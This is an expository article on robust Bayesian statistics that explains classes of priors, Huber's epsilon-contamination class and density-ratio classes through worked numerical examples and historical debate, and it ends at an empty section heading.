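# Epsilon-contamination and neighborhood classes of priors in robust Bayesian analysis

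## Why one prior was replaced by a class of priors

Robust Bayesian analysis is the study of how far the conclusions of a Bayesian analysis depend on inputs that nobody can specify exactly. Most of the work concerns the prior distribution, the probabilities that an analyst assigns to the possible values of an unknown quantity before seeing the data. An ordinary Bayesian analysis uses one prior and gives one answer. A robust analysis uses a class of priors, often all those close to one that an expert has supplied, and reports the smallest and largest answers that the class produces. Statisticians worked out the main classes between the 1970s and the 1990s.

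### One prior, then many

*Prior Influence in Bayesian Statistics* (Lavine, 1987) gives a small example that uses all the basic terms. A trial succeeds with an unknown probability θ, which can only be 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9. The analyst's prior gives probability 0.8 to θ = 0.1 and probability 0.1 to each of the other two values. One trial takes place and fails. The likelihood is the probability of that failure under each value of θ. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by the likelihood for each value and divides by the sum of these products. The result is the posterior, the analyst's probabilities after seeing the data.

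| θ | Prior | Likelihood of a failure | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.960 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.027 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.013 |

The products add up to 0.75, which is the marginal likelihood, the probability of the observed data averaged over the prior. A very small value would mean that the data were improbable under the prior. A 95% credible interval is a range of θ that holds 95% of the posterior probability. Here θ has only three possible values, so the interval becomes a credible set, and the single value 0.1 is enough because it holds 96%. The probability that the next trial succeeds is the posterior average of θ, about 0.129.

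Now suppose that the analyst is confident about the 0.8 but has no real opinion on how to divide the remaining 0.2 between the two high values. Every split is then as good as the even one, and together the splits form an infinite class of priors, Γ. The probability of a success on the next trial is 0.137 if all of the 0.2 goes on θ = 0.8, and 0.122 if it all goes on θ = 0.9. The interval from 0.122 to 0.137 is the posterior range. For the probability of an event, the ends of such an interval are called the lower and upper probabilities. The value θ = 0.1 has a lower posterior probability of 0.947 and an upper one of 0.973, so the 95% credible set has a posterior probability slightly below 95% under some priors in the class.

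Oddly, moving prior weight from a success rate of 0.8 to 0.9 lowers the predicted chance of success. Lavine explains that a failure is less likely at 0.9 than at 0.8, so Bayes' theorem discounts the moved weight more heavily and the posterior puts more weight on 0.1. An analyst who checks sensitivity by trying two or three alternative priors can easily change the prior in the wrong direction and miss the extremes, which is a good reason to compute them.

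### How a range over infinitely many priors can be computed

Most of the posterior answers that people want have the same form. Write π for the prior, f(x|θ) for the likelihood of the data x, and φ(θ) for the quantity of interest. The posterior expectation of φ is

E[φ(θ) | x] = ∫ φ(θ) f(x|θ) π(dθ) / ∫ f(x|θ) π(dθ).

Posterior means, posterior probabilities, predictions and expected losses all fit this formula with a suitable φ. Both integrals are linear in the prior, so under an equal mixture of two priors, each integral is the average of its values under the two. In the example, the numerators at the two extreme splits are 0.104 and 0.090, and the denominators are 0.76 and 0.74. The even split gives their averages, 0.097 and 0.75. Lavine credits the statistician James Berger with the name "ratio-linear" for quantities of this form. A posterior variance is not ratio-linear, because it involves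 the square of a posterior mean, and it takes more work to handle.

The ratio itself is not linear, but a simple trick removes the denominator. Pick a trial value q. The posterior expectation exceeds q exactly when

∫ (φ(θ) − q) f(x|θ) π(dθ) > 0,

and the left side is linear in π. To find out whether any prior in the class pushes the answer above q, it is enough to maximise this one linear expression over the class. If the maximum is positive, the top of the posterior range lies above q; if not, it lies at or below q. Repeating the test while halving the interval that must contain the answer gives the upper end to any accuracy, and the lower end works the same way.

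The maximisation is usually easy because a linear expression over a convex class (one that contains every mixture of its members) reaches its maximum at an extreme member, and the extreme members of the common classes have a simple shape. With q = 0.13 in the example, (θ − q) f(x|θ) is 0.134 at θ = 0.8 and 0.077 at θ = 0.9, so the maximising prior puts all the free weight on θ = 0.8. Convexity also means that every value between the two ends of the range is the posterior expectation under some prior in the class, because the expectation changes continuously as one prior is gradually mixed into another.

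Lavine applies the method to an unknown success probability, starting from a uniform prior on the interval from 0 to 1. The class contains every prior whose density stays between half and twice the uniform density. After five successes and five failures, the probability of success on the next trial is 0.5 under the uniform prior, and its largest value over the class is about 0.58. By symmetry, the smallest is about 0.42. After ten successes and ten failures, the largest value is still about 0.56.

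### From Good's intervals to Berger's criterion

The idea that a person's probabilities have upper and lower limits is older than these calculations. The mathematician I. J. Good defended it from about 1950. In a 1971 paper, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, he wrote that "most subjective probabilities are regarded as belonging only to some interval of values". People make comparative judgments, such as that one event is at least as probable as another. Combined with the axioms of probability, these judgments imply further inequalities but rarely exact probabilities.

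Good repeated the case at a 1979 meeting in Valencia, whose proceedings Bernardo, DeGroot and colleagues published as *Bayesian Statistics* (1980). He wrote there that putting the probability of rain tomorrow at 0.3057876289 would only be a joke. He also recounted that John Maynard Keynes had argued in 1921 that some probabilities cannot be compared, and that Bernard Koopman had supplied axioms for that position in 1940. Good himself had shown that the simplest theory of this kind amounts to a theory of upper and lower probabilities, which Cedric Smith justified in 1961 with convex sets of priors. In practice, Good often used exact probabilities as a convenient approximation.

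A more practical line of work began with a 1963 paper for psychologists by Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage, which Kadane and Srinivasan credit with early work on sensitivity to the prior. Its theory of "precise measurement" concerns experiments so informative that the exact prior hardly matters. A simple version of the argument assumes that the likelihood is concentrated on some region, with the area under it outside the region at most α times the area inside. It also assumes that the prior density varies by at most a factor of 1 + β inside the region, and outside never exceeds K times its smallest value inside. Then the posterior probability outside the region is at most αK. If an event inside the region has posterior probability p under a flat prior, its posterior probability under the actual prior is between roughly p/(1 + β + αK) and (1 + β)p. With α = 0.0001, β = 0.05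 and K = 100, if the flat prior gives an event a posterior probability of 0.50, any prior that meets these conditions gives it one between about 0.47 and 0.53.

In his review *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness*, Pericchi (1998) counts this as one of the first classes of priors. He notes that, unusually, the class is defined only after the data are observed, because the likelihood determines the region where the prior must be nearly flat. The theory shows when one convenient prior can stand in for many, but it doesn't provide a method for cases where one prior cannot.

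Berger made insensitivity to the prior a general standard. He set out the position in a 1984 chapter, *The Robust Bayesian Viewpoint*, and Lavine quotes a 1986 statement of it, that an answer is good only if it would approximately equal the Bayesian answer "for any reasonable sampling model and prior distribution". An analyst can check this by computing the posterior range over the class of priors. Bose writes in *Bayesian robustness with shape-constrained priors and mixture priors* that a small range means that one has robustness. A wide range shows that people with defensible priors could still disagree after seeing the same data.

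The analysis then depends on which priors count as reasonable. Lavine aims for a class that contains almost all of the plausible priors and almost none of the implausible ones. A class that is too small makes conclusions look more robust than they are, while one that is too large produces wide posterior ranges because it includes priors that nobody holds. Berger later listed several further criteria for a good class, including ease of elicitation.

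Berger's statement also covers the sampling model, but most later work holds it fixed. Pericchi defends this restriction because statisticians regard the prior as the weakest part of the analysis and because methods for choosing between models deal better with errors in the sampling model. He concedes that those errors typically matter more. Mendoza and Gutierrez Pena (2010) hold that a robustness check should cover the sampling model, the prior and the loss function. When only the prior varies, a narrow posterior range is conditional on the sampling model, and the true answer can lie well outside that range if the model is wrong.

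### Two readings of a class

The same class of priors can be interpreted in different ways. Under what Pericchi calls the sensitivity analysis interpretation, each member is a prior that someone could sensibly hold given the available information, and the range of results shows how much the choice among them matters. Under the collective interpretation, which Pericchi describes as "a reasonable class of priors and not a class of reasonable priors", the class as a whole is a single statement of upper and lower probabilities, and its members need not be individually plausible.

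Neighborhood classes belong mainly with the sensitivity reading. Each class contains a base prior π0, the distribution the expert gave, and the priors near it. In *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, Berger and Berliner (1986) write the best-known form as (1 − ε)π0 + εq, where ε is the amount of error in π0 that the analyst considers possible and q is a contaminating distribution.

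Pericchi illustrates the collective reading with a class of priors meant to express near-ignorance about a location θ. The class holds all double-exponential priors (two exponential curves back to back, forming a peak) with a fixed spread τ and a centre anywhere on the real line. It deliberately includes a prior centred at one million, although hardly anyone believes that θ lies near there, because allowing every centre makes the lower and upper prior probabilities that θ exceeds any given number 0 and 1. The class still allows some learning from data. For one normal observation x with standard deviation σ, a short calculation shows that every posterior mean lies within √2σ²/τ of x, which gives x ± 0.71 when σ = 1 and τ = 2.

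The width of that range is the same wherever x falls, because the near-ignorance class has no preferred location for the data to contradict. Pericchi notes that a neighborhood class, by contrast, gives less precise posterior answers when the data and prior conflict.

The choice of reading also determines what counts as a defect in the class. If one absurd prior sets the end of a posterior range, a statistician who takes the sensitivity reading has a reason to remove it and report a narrower range. On the collective reading, the prior's absurdity is not a reason to remove it, and removing it would change the opinion that the class expresses. The two camps disagreed early on. At Valencia, Javier Girón and Sixto Ríos presented an axiomatic theory in which a decision maker cannot always compare two options, and proved that such a person behaves as if holding a set of priors. Ludovico Piccinato,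 a discussant, preferred to treat the theory as sensitivity analysis. Girón and Ríos answered that this would cover only one aspect of it.

### The strict Bayesian objection

Many Bayesians, most prominently Dennis Lindley, saw no need for classes of priors. *The 1988 Wald Memorial Lectures* (Lindley, 1990) restates his view that coherence leads to the Bayesian position. Coherence means, roughly, that no combination of bets based on a person's judgments guarantees a loss. If coherent people have exact probabilities, then someone who offers only an interval has not finished thinking and should work harder at eliciting the prior.

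Coherence supports exact probabilities less strongly than this suggests. Pericchi cites a 1991 proof by Peter Walley that coherent behaviour does not require the assumption that a person can draw arbitrarily fine distinctions between probabilities. Further elicitation also has practical limits. At Valencia, James Dickey presented a method for fitting probability models to expert opinion. He observed that an expert typically answers more questions than the model needs, so the answers contradict each other and the model can only be fitted approximately. Morris DeGroot, commenting on that paper, wondered whether the same expert would give the same values in the morning and in the afternoon.

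DeGroot nevertheless thought it crude to divide all priors into possible and impossible ones, and suggested handling vagueness by assigning probabilities to the priors themselves. A distribution of this kind is a hyperprior, and a model with several such layers is a hierarchical model. Savage had already noticed in 1954 that averaging over the hyperprior collapses the layers into one ordinary prior. In the opening example, a uniform hyperprior over all the possible splits of the 0.2 averages to the even split. The answer is 0.129 again, and the range from 0.122 to 0.137 has disappeared, although the analyst knows no more about the split than before.

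A different hyperprior gives a different number. For example, one that on average favours θ = 0.8 over θ = 0.9 by three to one gives 0.133. The arbitrary choice is now of the hyperprior instead of the prior, and an analyst who is unsure about the hyperprior can let it vary over a class. Pericchi lists the resulting set of priors as a mixture class and recommends it for problems with many parameters. In the example, letting the hyperprior vary without restriction gives exactly the original range.

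Good accepted Savage's arithmetic but did not regard it as an objection. If the probabilities at the top of a hierarchy are imprecise, he argued in the Bernardo and colleagues volume, the averaged prior is imprecise as well. He thought that the higher levels were "woollier" but that their imprecision mattered less. He would stop adding levels when another was no longer worth the trouble. Imprecision at the higher levels does not always matter less, however. Tom Leonard replied that in one of Good's own models, for the probabilities of several categories, an arbitrarily small change far out in the tail of the hyperprior could change the final answer substantially. A hyperprior can help organise vague opinions, but its influence needs checking like that of any other prior.

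At Valencia, Lindley asked how a partially ignorant person should act. Consider a ticket that pays 1 if the next trial in the example succeeds. At a price of 0.12, buying is favourable under every prior in the class, and at 0.14 it is unfavourable under every prior. At 0.125 the answer depends on which prior in the class is used, whereas under the single prior the ticket is worth 0.129 and buying is favourable. Girón and Ríos replied that a person with limited information can rule out some options but cannot expect to rank all the rest, and that choosing among those at random would amount to using a hierarchical model after all. Their reply fairly describes what the person knows, but it leaves the choice at 0.125 open. Someone who has to decide needs an extra rule, such as judging each option by its worst expected result over the class.

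## Huber's arbitrary contamination class and its posterior range

Statisticians who studied estimates that remain reliable despite bad data already judged methods by their worst result. Peter Huber, a Swiss statistician, developed much of the mathematics for this work in the 1960s. His description of bad data later became the first ε-contamination class of priors.

### From contaminated data to contaminated priors

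Suppose a laboratory's measurements follow a normal distribution, except that about one in twenty is a gross error such as a misplaced decimal point. Huber's model for such data is the mixture (1 − ε)f + εg, where f is the normal density, ε is the share of errors and g is their unknown distribution. In *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, Huber (1964, reprinted 1992) looked for estimators of the centre of f that perform well under contamination. The best ones lie between the sample mean, which one extreme value can shift by any amount, and the sample median, which wastes information when the data are clean. In *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, Hampel (1992) credits the paper with the first general mathematical definitions of an approximately valid model.

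Huber (1973), in *Minimax tests and the Neyman-Pearson lemma for capacities*, a joint paper with Volker Strassen, also applied the idea to tests between two hypotheses that the analyst knows only approximately. Each hypothesis becomes a set of distributions, described by its upper probabilities. A prior that is known only approximately can be treated the same way. Sivaganesan (1993), in *Range of the Posterior Probability of an Interval*, credits another of Huber's 1973 papers with doing this and deriving the range of the posterior probability. Peña and Zamar (1993), in *On Bayesian Robustness*, list an earlier Bayesian use of the mixture, by George Box and George Tiao in 1968.

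Huber's class keeps the base prior π0 and ε fixed and places no restriction on the contamination q:

Γ = {(1 − ε)π0 + εq : q is any probability distribution}.

The formula has the same form as the model for data, but the ε in a prior is a judgment about how far to trust π0. In the data model, ε is the frequency of wild measurements, which one can estimate roughly from a long series. A prior has no contaminated values to count, because there is only one θ and nobody observes it.

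Equivalently, the class contains exactly those priors that give every event at least 1 − ε times its base probability. With ε = 0.1, an event with a base probability of 0.5 can have any prior probability from 0.45 to 0.55, and an event with a base probability of 0.001 can have any from 0.0009 to 0.1009. The class therefore allows modest errors about common events and very large proportional errors about rare ones, but these large errors can only make the rare event more likely.

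### Finding the extreme priors

Let C be a set of values of θ, such as a credible interval. Write P0(C|x) for its posterior probability under the base prior and m0 for the marginal likelihood under that prior. Under a contaminated prior, the posterior probability of C is

P(C|x) = [(1 − ε)m0·P0(C|x) + εa] / [(1 − ε)m0 + εa + εb],

where a is the integral of the likelihood f(x|θ) over C, weighted by q, and b is the same integral outside C. The analyst's choice of q affects only a and b. Raising a adds the same amount to the top and bottom of a fraction that is at most one, so the fraction rises or stays at one. Raising b adds only to the bottom, so the fraction falls.

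For the upper bound, q should therefore make b zero and a as large as possible. Putting any of q outside C would waste it. Inside C, the weighted average of the likelihood cannot exceed the highest value that the likelihood takes there, and q reaches that value by putting all its weight on the single point where it occurs. The best q is a point mass. For the lower bound the same reasoning applies with the sets exchanged, and q becomes a point mass at the most likely value outside C. If S_in and S_out are the highest values of the likelihood inside and outside C, then

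Upper = [(1 − ε)m0·P0(C|x) + ε·S_in] / [(1 − ε)m0 + ε·S_in],

Lower = (1 − ε)m0·P0(C|x) / [(1 − ε)m0 + ε·S_out].

If the likelihood approaches its highest value without reaching it, a sequence of point masses comes as close to the bound as desired.

Al-Labadi and Evans (2015), in *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures*, write the result more compactly. Dividing the numerator and denominator by (1 − ε)m0 turns the lower bound into P0(C|x) / (1 + ε*r), where ε* = ε/(1 − ε) and r = S_out/m0. The ratio r compares how well one value of θ outside C explains the data with how well values drawn from the base prior explain the data on average. The lower bound is far below P0(C|x) only if r or ε is large.

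Huber's formula is also a special case of a more general one. Wasserman and Kadane (1990), in *Bayes' Theorem for Choquet Capacities*, bound the posterior probability of a set over any class of priors, using two averages computed from upper probabilities instead of ordinary ones. Under technical conditions on the class, their bound is exact if and only if the upper prior probability is "2-alternating", meaning that for any events A and B, the upper probabilities of "A or B" and "A and B" sum to no more than the upper probabilities of A and of B. Huber's class satisfies this condition because its upper probability for any possible event is (1 − ε) times the base probability, plus ε. When A and B overlap, the two sums are equal. When they do not, the first sum includes ε once and the second includes it twice. Caprio, Sale and colleagues (2023), in *A Novel Bayes' Theorem for Upper Probabilities*,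 have since generalised the bound.

### A normal example

In this example, x is a single observation from a normal distribution with unknown mean θ and variance 1. The base prior for θ is normal with mean 0 and variance 2, and ε is 0.1. Under the base prior, the marginal density m0 of x is normal with mean 0 and variance 3. The posterior for θ is normal with mean 2x/3 and variance 2/3. The set C is the 95% credible interval from that posterior, so P0(C|x) = 0.95.

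At x = 1, the interval is (−0.93, 2.27) and m0 is 0.195. The likelihood peaks at θ = 1, inside C, where it equals 0.399. Outside C it is highest at the nearer end, 2.27, where it equals 0.179. The base prior contributes 0.9 × 0.195 = 0.1755 to each denominator and 95% of that, 0.1667, to each numerator. The bounds are

Upper = (0.1667 + 0.0399) / (0.1755 + 0.0399) = 0.96,

Lower = 0.1667 / (0.1755 + 0.0179) = 0.86.

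At x = 3, the interval is (0.40, 3.60) and m0 is only 0.0514. The highest likelihood outside C is 0.333, at θ = 3.60. The base prior now contributes 0.0463 to each denominator and 0.0439 to each numerator, and the bounds are

Upper = (0.0439 + 0.0399) / (0.0463 + 0.0399) = 0.97,

Lower = 0.0439 / (0.0463 + 0.0333) = 0.55.

The same steps give the range for other observations.

| x | m0 | 95% interval C | Lower | Upper |
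|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.230 | (−1.60, 1.60) | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.195 | (−0.93, 2.27) | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.118 | (−0.27, 2.93) | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.051 | (0.40, 3.60) | 0.55 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.016 | (1.07, 4.27) | 0.26 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.004 | (1.73, 4.93) | 0.07 | 1.00 |

Before the observation, the range for the probability of any interval is exactly 0.1 wide, because the contamination can put all its weight inside or outside the interval. For this interval, the range is still about 0.1 wide after observing x = 1, but it is 0.42 wide after observing x = 3, which leaves the analyst with a much vaguer probability than before.

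The posterior mean also reaches its extremes when the prior combines the base prior with a single point mass, but the point is no longer at the peak of the likelihood, because a value further out shifts the mean more. At x = 1 the posterior mean is 0.67 under the base prior and ranges from 0.58 to 0.83 over the class. At x = 3 it is 2.00 and ranges from 1.88 to 2.69. The upper end comes from a point mass near θ = 3.9.

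### Why a surprising observation widens the range

The value of m0 at x = 3 is about a quarter of its value at x = 1. The contamination has a prior weight of 0.1 in both cases, but Bayes' theorem reweights the two parts of the prior by how well each explains the data. Under the prior that gives the lower bound, the point mass has 9% of the posterior probability at x = 1 and 42% at x = 3.

The lower bound also falls because the base prior pulls the credible interval towards 0, so at x = 3 the upper end of the interval lies closer to the peak of the likelihood. This change alone would lower the bound from 0.86 to 0.80, and the fall in m0 alone would lower it to 0.69. Together they lower it to 0.55.

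Statisticians call this prior-data conflict, meaning that the data favour values of θ that have low prior probability. The conflict at x = 3 is mild, because under the base prior an observation at least that far from 0 occurs about one time in twelve.

Al-Labadi and Evans show how extreme the effect can become. They drew 20 observations from a normal distribution with mean 0 and used a base prior centred at 0.5 with variance 1. The marginal likelihood under a contamination could then be at most 4.7 times m0. When they drew 20 observations from a distribution with mean 4 and kept the same prior, this maximum rose to about 2,097 times m0. With ε = 0.1, a suitable point mass could take 34% of the posterior probability in the first case and 99.6% in the second. Even the factor of 4.7 is mostly due to sample size, because the likelihood's peak sharpens as data accumulate.

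The width of the range also depends on which interval the analyst reports. Al-Labadi and Evans prove that among sets with the same posterior probability under the base prior, provided it is at least one half, the set of values with the highest likelihood has the smallest gap between upper and lower probability. In the example with x = 3, that set is the interval (0.66, 5.34), centred on the observation. Like the earlier interval, it has a base posterior probability of 95%, but its range is 0.90 to 0.97 instead of 0.55 to 0.97. However, it is nearly 50% longer.

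Much of the alarming result at x = 3 therefore arises because the interval's upper end lies close to the best-supported value of θ. A better interval doesn't remove the conflict, since at x = 10 even the most robust 95% set has a lower probability of about 0.02.

### Priors that nobody holds

The lower bound of 0.55 comes from a prior that puts 90% of its weight on the expert's normal distribution and 10% on the single value θ = 3.60. No expert would describe an opinion about a continuous quantity that way. The choice of 3.60 is even odder, because it is the end of an interval that the analyst could compute only after seeing x. If x had been 1, the value would have been 2.27.

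This is a serious complaint for anyone who takes the sensitivity reading. Banning point masses would not answer it, because spreading the 10% evenly between 3.60 and 3.70 still gives a lower bound of 0.56. The ban would have to exclude narrow bumps too. Restricting the shape of the whole prior narrows the range much more. Sivaganesan worked the same example with priors that keep a single peak at 0 and obtained ranges of 0.945 to 0.951 at x = 1 and 0.861 to 0.963 at x = 3.

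Owhadi and Scovel (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, object to using the data to choose the worst prior. They regard extreme sensitivity as inherent in this kind of analysis when information is finite, and ask whether robustness requires leaving the framework. One of their examples limits how much the probability of the observed data can vary within the class. A strict limit makes the answers robust but prevents learning, and relaxing it to allow learning makes them fragile.

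Huber's class partly protects against this because every prior in it gives the data a density of at least (1 − ε)m0, so the contamination never completely determines the posterior. This protection works well when the data fit the base prior but disappears as m0 falls towards zero, as the last rows of the table show.

Huber's class can be defended on the ground that its bound is safe. Any restricted class with the same π0 and ε lies inside it and so cannot have a wider range. Suppose that an analyst would act in the same way whenever the probability of C exceeded 0.8. At x = 1 the lower bound is 0.86, so the analyst can act without asking the expert more about the shape of the prior. At x = 3 the bound is not enough to decide the action, so the analyst has a reason to ask. The wide range at x = 3 is not evidence that sensible priors disagree, since an absurd prior sets its lower end. The bound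 is also safe only against errors that the class covers, so if the expert's distribution deserves less than 90% of the weight, the true answer may lie outside the range.

The complaint does not apply under the collective reading, but the analyst must then accept the opinion that the whole class represents, including that 10% of the prior probability could be assigned to any value.

The bound also takes little computation, because it requires no search over priors. An analyst who has finished an ordinary Bayesian analysis already has P0(C|x) and usually m0, and needs only the highest likelihood inside C and the highest outside it. When the unknown takes finitely many values, there is one extreme prior for each value that could receive the point mass. *Robustness analysis of Bayesian networks with local convex sets of distributions* (Cozman 1997, posted 2013) gives a car-repair example in which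 the expert's probabilities for an old and a new battery are 0.75 and 0.25. With ε = 0.2, the extreme priors are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.4), and every other prior in the class is a mixture of the two.

Cozman works with Bayesian networks, which build a joint distribution over many variables from smaller conditional distributions. When the whole joint distribution is contaminated, inference takes no more computation, in order of magnitude, than ordinary inference in the network. It can take far more when the conditional distributions are contaminated separately, because one exact method runs an ordinary inference for every combination of extreme points, and the number of combinations multiplies with each uncertain distribution.

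The class remains in use because its bounds are tractable. In *Robust Predictive Uncertainty and Double Descent*, Mukherjee (2026) applies Huber-style contamination to regression on randomly generated features of the inputs. Mukherjee contaminates both the likelihood and the prior, by separate amounts, and still obtains explicit bounds on the predictive density.

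## Intervals of measures and density-ratio classes

Huber's posterior range reaches its endpoints at priors with point masses that no expert would include. DeRobertis and Hartigan (1981), in *Bayesian Inference Using Intervals of Measures*, proposed a class that can exclude these point masses. It contains every prior whose weight on each region of θ lies between a lower and an upper bound that the analyst chooses.

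### Weights that need not add up to one

A measure assigns a non-negative weight to every set of values of θ, and a prior distribution is a measure whose total weight is one. To define this class, the analyst chooses a lower measure L and an upper measure U, with L(A) ≤ U(A) for every set A. The interval contains every measure Q between L and U, and dividing Q by its total weight gives a prior in the class. If L and U have densities l(θ) and u(θ), each prior density in the class is a curve between l and u, rescaled to have area one.

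In the opening example, θ was 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9, with base probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Let L equal this base prior and let U equal 2L. The weights 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2 then lie between the bounds. They add up to 1.2, and dividing by this total gives a prior with probabilities of about 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17.

Multiplying L and U by the same number leaves the class unchanged, because normalization cancels the common factor, so the bounds restrict only ratios. Under the base prior, θ = 0.1 is eight times as probable as θ = 0.8, and within the class it can be from four to sixteen times as probable. In general, π(θ)/π(θ′) must lie between l(θ)/u(θ′) and u(θ)/l(θ′) for any two values θ and θ′. Wang, Evans and Nott (2025), in *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference*, trace the name "density ratio class" to a 1990 paper by Berger.

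Bayes' theorem multiplies l, u and every curve between them by the likelihood. The likelihood is never negative, so each curve stays between the new bounds, and the posterior class is another interval of measures, with bounds L_x and U_x. After one failure, the bounds in the example are as follows.

| θ | L | U | Likelihood of a failure | L_x | U_x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 1.44 |
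| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

To make a set A as probable as possible, a prior should have the largest permitted weight on A and the smallest permitted weight everywhere else. This gives

Upper = U_x(A) / [U_x(A) + L_x(not A)],

Lower = L_x(A) / [L_x(A) + U_x(not A)].

For θ = 0.1, the upper posterior probability is 1.44/(1.44 + 0.03) = 0.980 and the lower is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.06) = 0.923. The base prior gives 0.960.

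### The equation for a posterior expectation

For a general quantity φ(θ), the test from the first section again removes the denominator. A trial value λ lies below the upper posterior expectation if some measure in the class makes the posterior-weighted total of φ − λ positive. Since the weights need not add up to one, the analyst can choose them separately at each θ. The best choice is the upper bound wherever φ exceeds λ and the lower bound wherever φ falls short of it. The upper posterior expectation is the value of λ at which the two parts balance:

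∫ (φ − λ)⁺ dU_x = ∫ (λ − φ)⁺ dL_x,

where the superscript plus means that negative values count as zero. The left side falls as λ rises and the right side grows, so there is only one solution. Exchanging L_x and U_x gives the equation for the lower expectation.

The probability of success on the next trial is the posterior expectation of θ. Its upper value λ solves 0.04(0.8 − λ) + 0.02(0.9 − λ) = 0.72(λ − 0.1), which gives 0.156. The lower value is 0.115, and the value under the single prior was 0.129.

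DeRobertis and Hartigan interpret an interval of measures as a person's acceptance of a family of bets. A bet is acceptable if its expected result is non-negative under every measure in the interval. The worst measure for the bettor puts the lower weight on the gains and the upper weight on the losses, so the gains must cover the losses under that measure. Someone who sells a ticket worth φ at price λ gains λ − φ when φ is below λ and loses φ − λ when φ is above λ. The equation above therefore gives the lowest price at which selling is acceptable. In the example, that person would sell a ticket that pays 1 on a success for 0.156 or more, would buy it for 0.115 or less, and has no commitment to trade at prices in between.

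The equation also works when the analyst can only sample from the posterior. The analyst replaces each integral with a sum over draws of θ from the posterior under U, weighting the draws where φ is below λ by l/u. Geweke and Petrella (1995), in *Prior Density Ratio Class Robustness in Econometrics*, developed a general method for computing the bounds from such draws. They applied it to two econometric models and found that a large-sample approximation to the bounds was sometimes poor.

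### A fixed factor on the odds

In the simplest density-ratio class, L is the base prior and U = kL, as in the example with k = 2. The posterior odds of an event are its posterior probability divided by the posterior probability that it doesn't occur. The upper posterior odds of any event are exactly k times its posterior odds under the base prior, and the lower posterior odds are the base prior's posterior odds divided by k.

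A 95% credible interval under the base prior has posterior odds of 19 to 1. With k = 2, the odds range from 9.5 to 38, so the interval's posterior probability ranges from 0.905 to 0.974. With k = 10, the probability ranges from 0.66 to 0.995. These ranges depend only on k and the base posterior probability of 0.95, so they are the same for every model and data set.

In the normal example from the previous section, with a base prior of mean 0 and variance 2, the posterior mean behaves the same way. With k = 2, it ranges over 2x/3 ± 0.23 for every observation x. The range is no wider at x = 10 than at x = 0, even though an observation as extreme as 10 has a probability of about 1 in 100 million under the base prior. By contrast, under Huber's class with ε = 0.1, the lower probability of the 95% interval fell from 0.90 at x = 0 to 0.07 at x = 5.

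A factor-k class cannot reveal prior-data conflict, because no member's density can be more than k times the base density anywhere, including in the tails, where the base prior puts little weight. With k = 2, an event with a base probability of 0.5 can have any prior probability from 0.33 to 0.67, a much wider range than Huber's class allows with ε = 0.1. But an event with a base probability of 0.001 can have a prior probability of at most about 0.002, whereas Huber's class allows up to 0.1009. If the base prior's tails are too thin, every prior in the factor-k class has tails that are too thin in nearly the same way.

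The class suits an analyst who believes the expert's odds are right to within a factor of k everywhere, including in the tails. That is a strong belief, because experts have the least experience with remote possibilities. If the analyst does not hold it, the narrow range at x = 10 comes from the choice of class and is not evidence that the conclusion is robust.

### An informative lower measure under a flat upper one

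The bounds don't have to be multiples of each other. Pericchi warns that choosing L and U can be very difficult, and describes a 1991 proposal by Walley and himself in which L is the expert's prior and U is a conventional "non-informative" prior, scaled to equal L at L's peak. For a location parameter, U can be a constant. The two bounds almost coincide near the peak, so the class allows little variation there. Further out, L falls away while U does not, so the class contains priors with much heavier tails than the expert's.

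A measure with constant density on the real line has infinite total weight, and DeRobertis and Hartigan extended Bayes' theorem to cover such measures. Before any data are observed, every bounded interval has a lower probability of zero under this class, because a prior in the class can put almost all of its weight outside the interval. A single normal observation makes the total weight of U_x finite.

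A less extreme choice is a normal upper measure with a larger variance than L. Wang and colleagues derive the condition under which one scaled normal density stays below another. When the two have the same centre, the total weight of U must be at least the total weight of L multiplied by the ratio of U's standard deviation to L's. In the normal example, U can therefore have a total weight of 2 and a variance of 8, which doubles the standard deviation. The factor-2 class has the same total weight, but here the extra weight is in the tails. The table gives the range of the posterior probability of the ordinary 95% interval under all three choices of U.

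| x | U = 2L | U normal, variance 8 | U flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.905 to 0.974 | 0.90 to 0.95 | 0.88 to 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.905 to 0.974 | 0.88 to 0.96 | 0.84 to 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.905 to 0.974 | 0.64 to 0.98 | 0.38 to 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.905 to 0.974 | 0.14 to 1.00 | 0.02 to 1.00 |

Wang and colleagues measure the size of a posterior class by r(x), the total weight of U_x divided by the total weight of L_x. With U = 2L, r(x) is always 2. With the wider normal, it is 1.15 at x = 0, 3.1 at x = 3 and 18.6 at x = 5, so the class shrinks after an unsurprising observation and expands after a surprising one. With the flat upper measure, r(x) is 1.2 at x = 0 and 79 at x = 5.

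The flat choice also makes elicitation easier, because the expert supplies one prior and the scaling of U follows from it. However, the analyst has less control, because they have no number to adjust if the range seems too wide.

The extreme priors are still strange. At x = 3, the measure that gives the lower bound of 0.38 follows the expert's normal curve from 0.40 to 3.60 and jumps to the flat level outside that interval. The jump at 3.60 multiplies the density by about 26. The measure also has infinite total weight, although ordinary priors that cut off the flat part far enough out come as close to the bound as desired. On the sensitivity reading, an analyst could reasonably want to exclude such jumps. Bose did so partly by restricting a density-ratio class to symmetric priors with a single peak. Computing the bounds then requires a numerical search, whose size depends on the number of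 peaks and troughs in a certain ratio of functions. Bose's results do not extend well to several parameters.

### Why the form of the class matters

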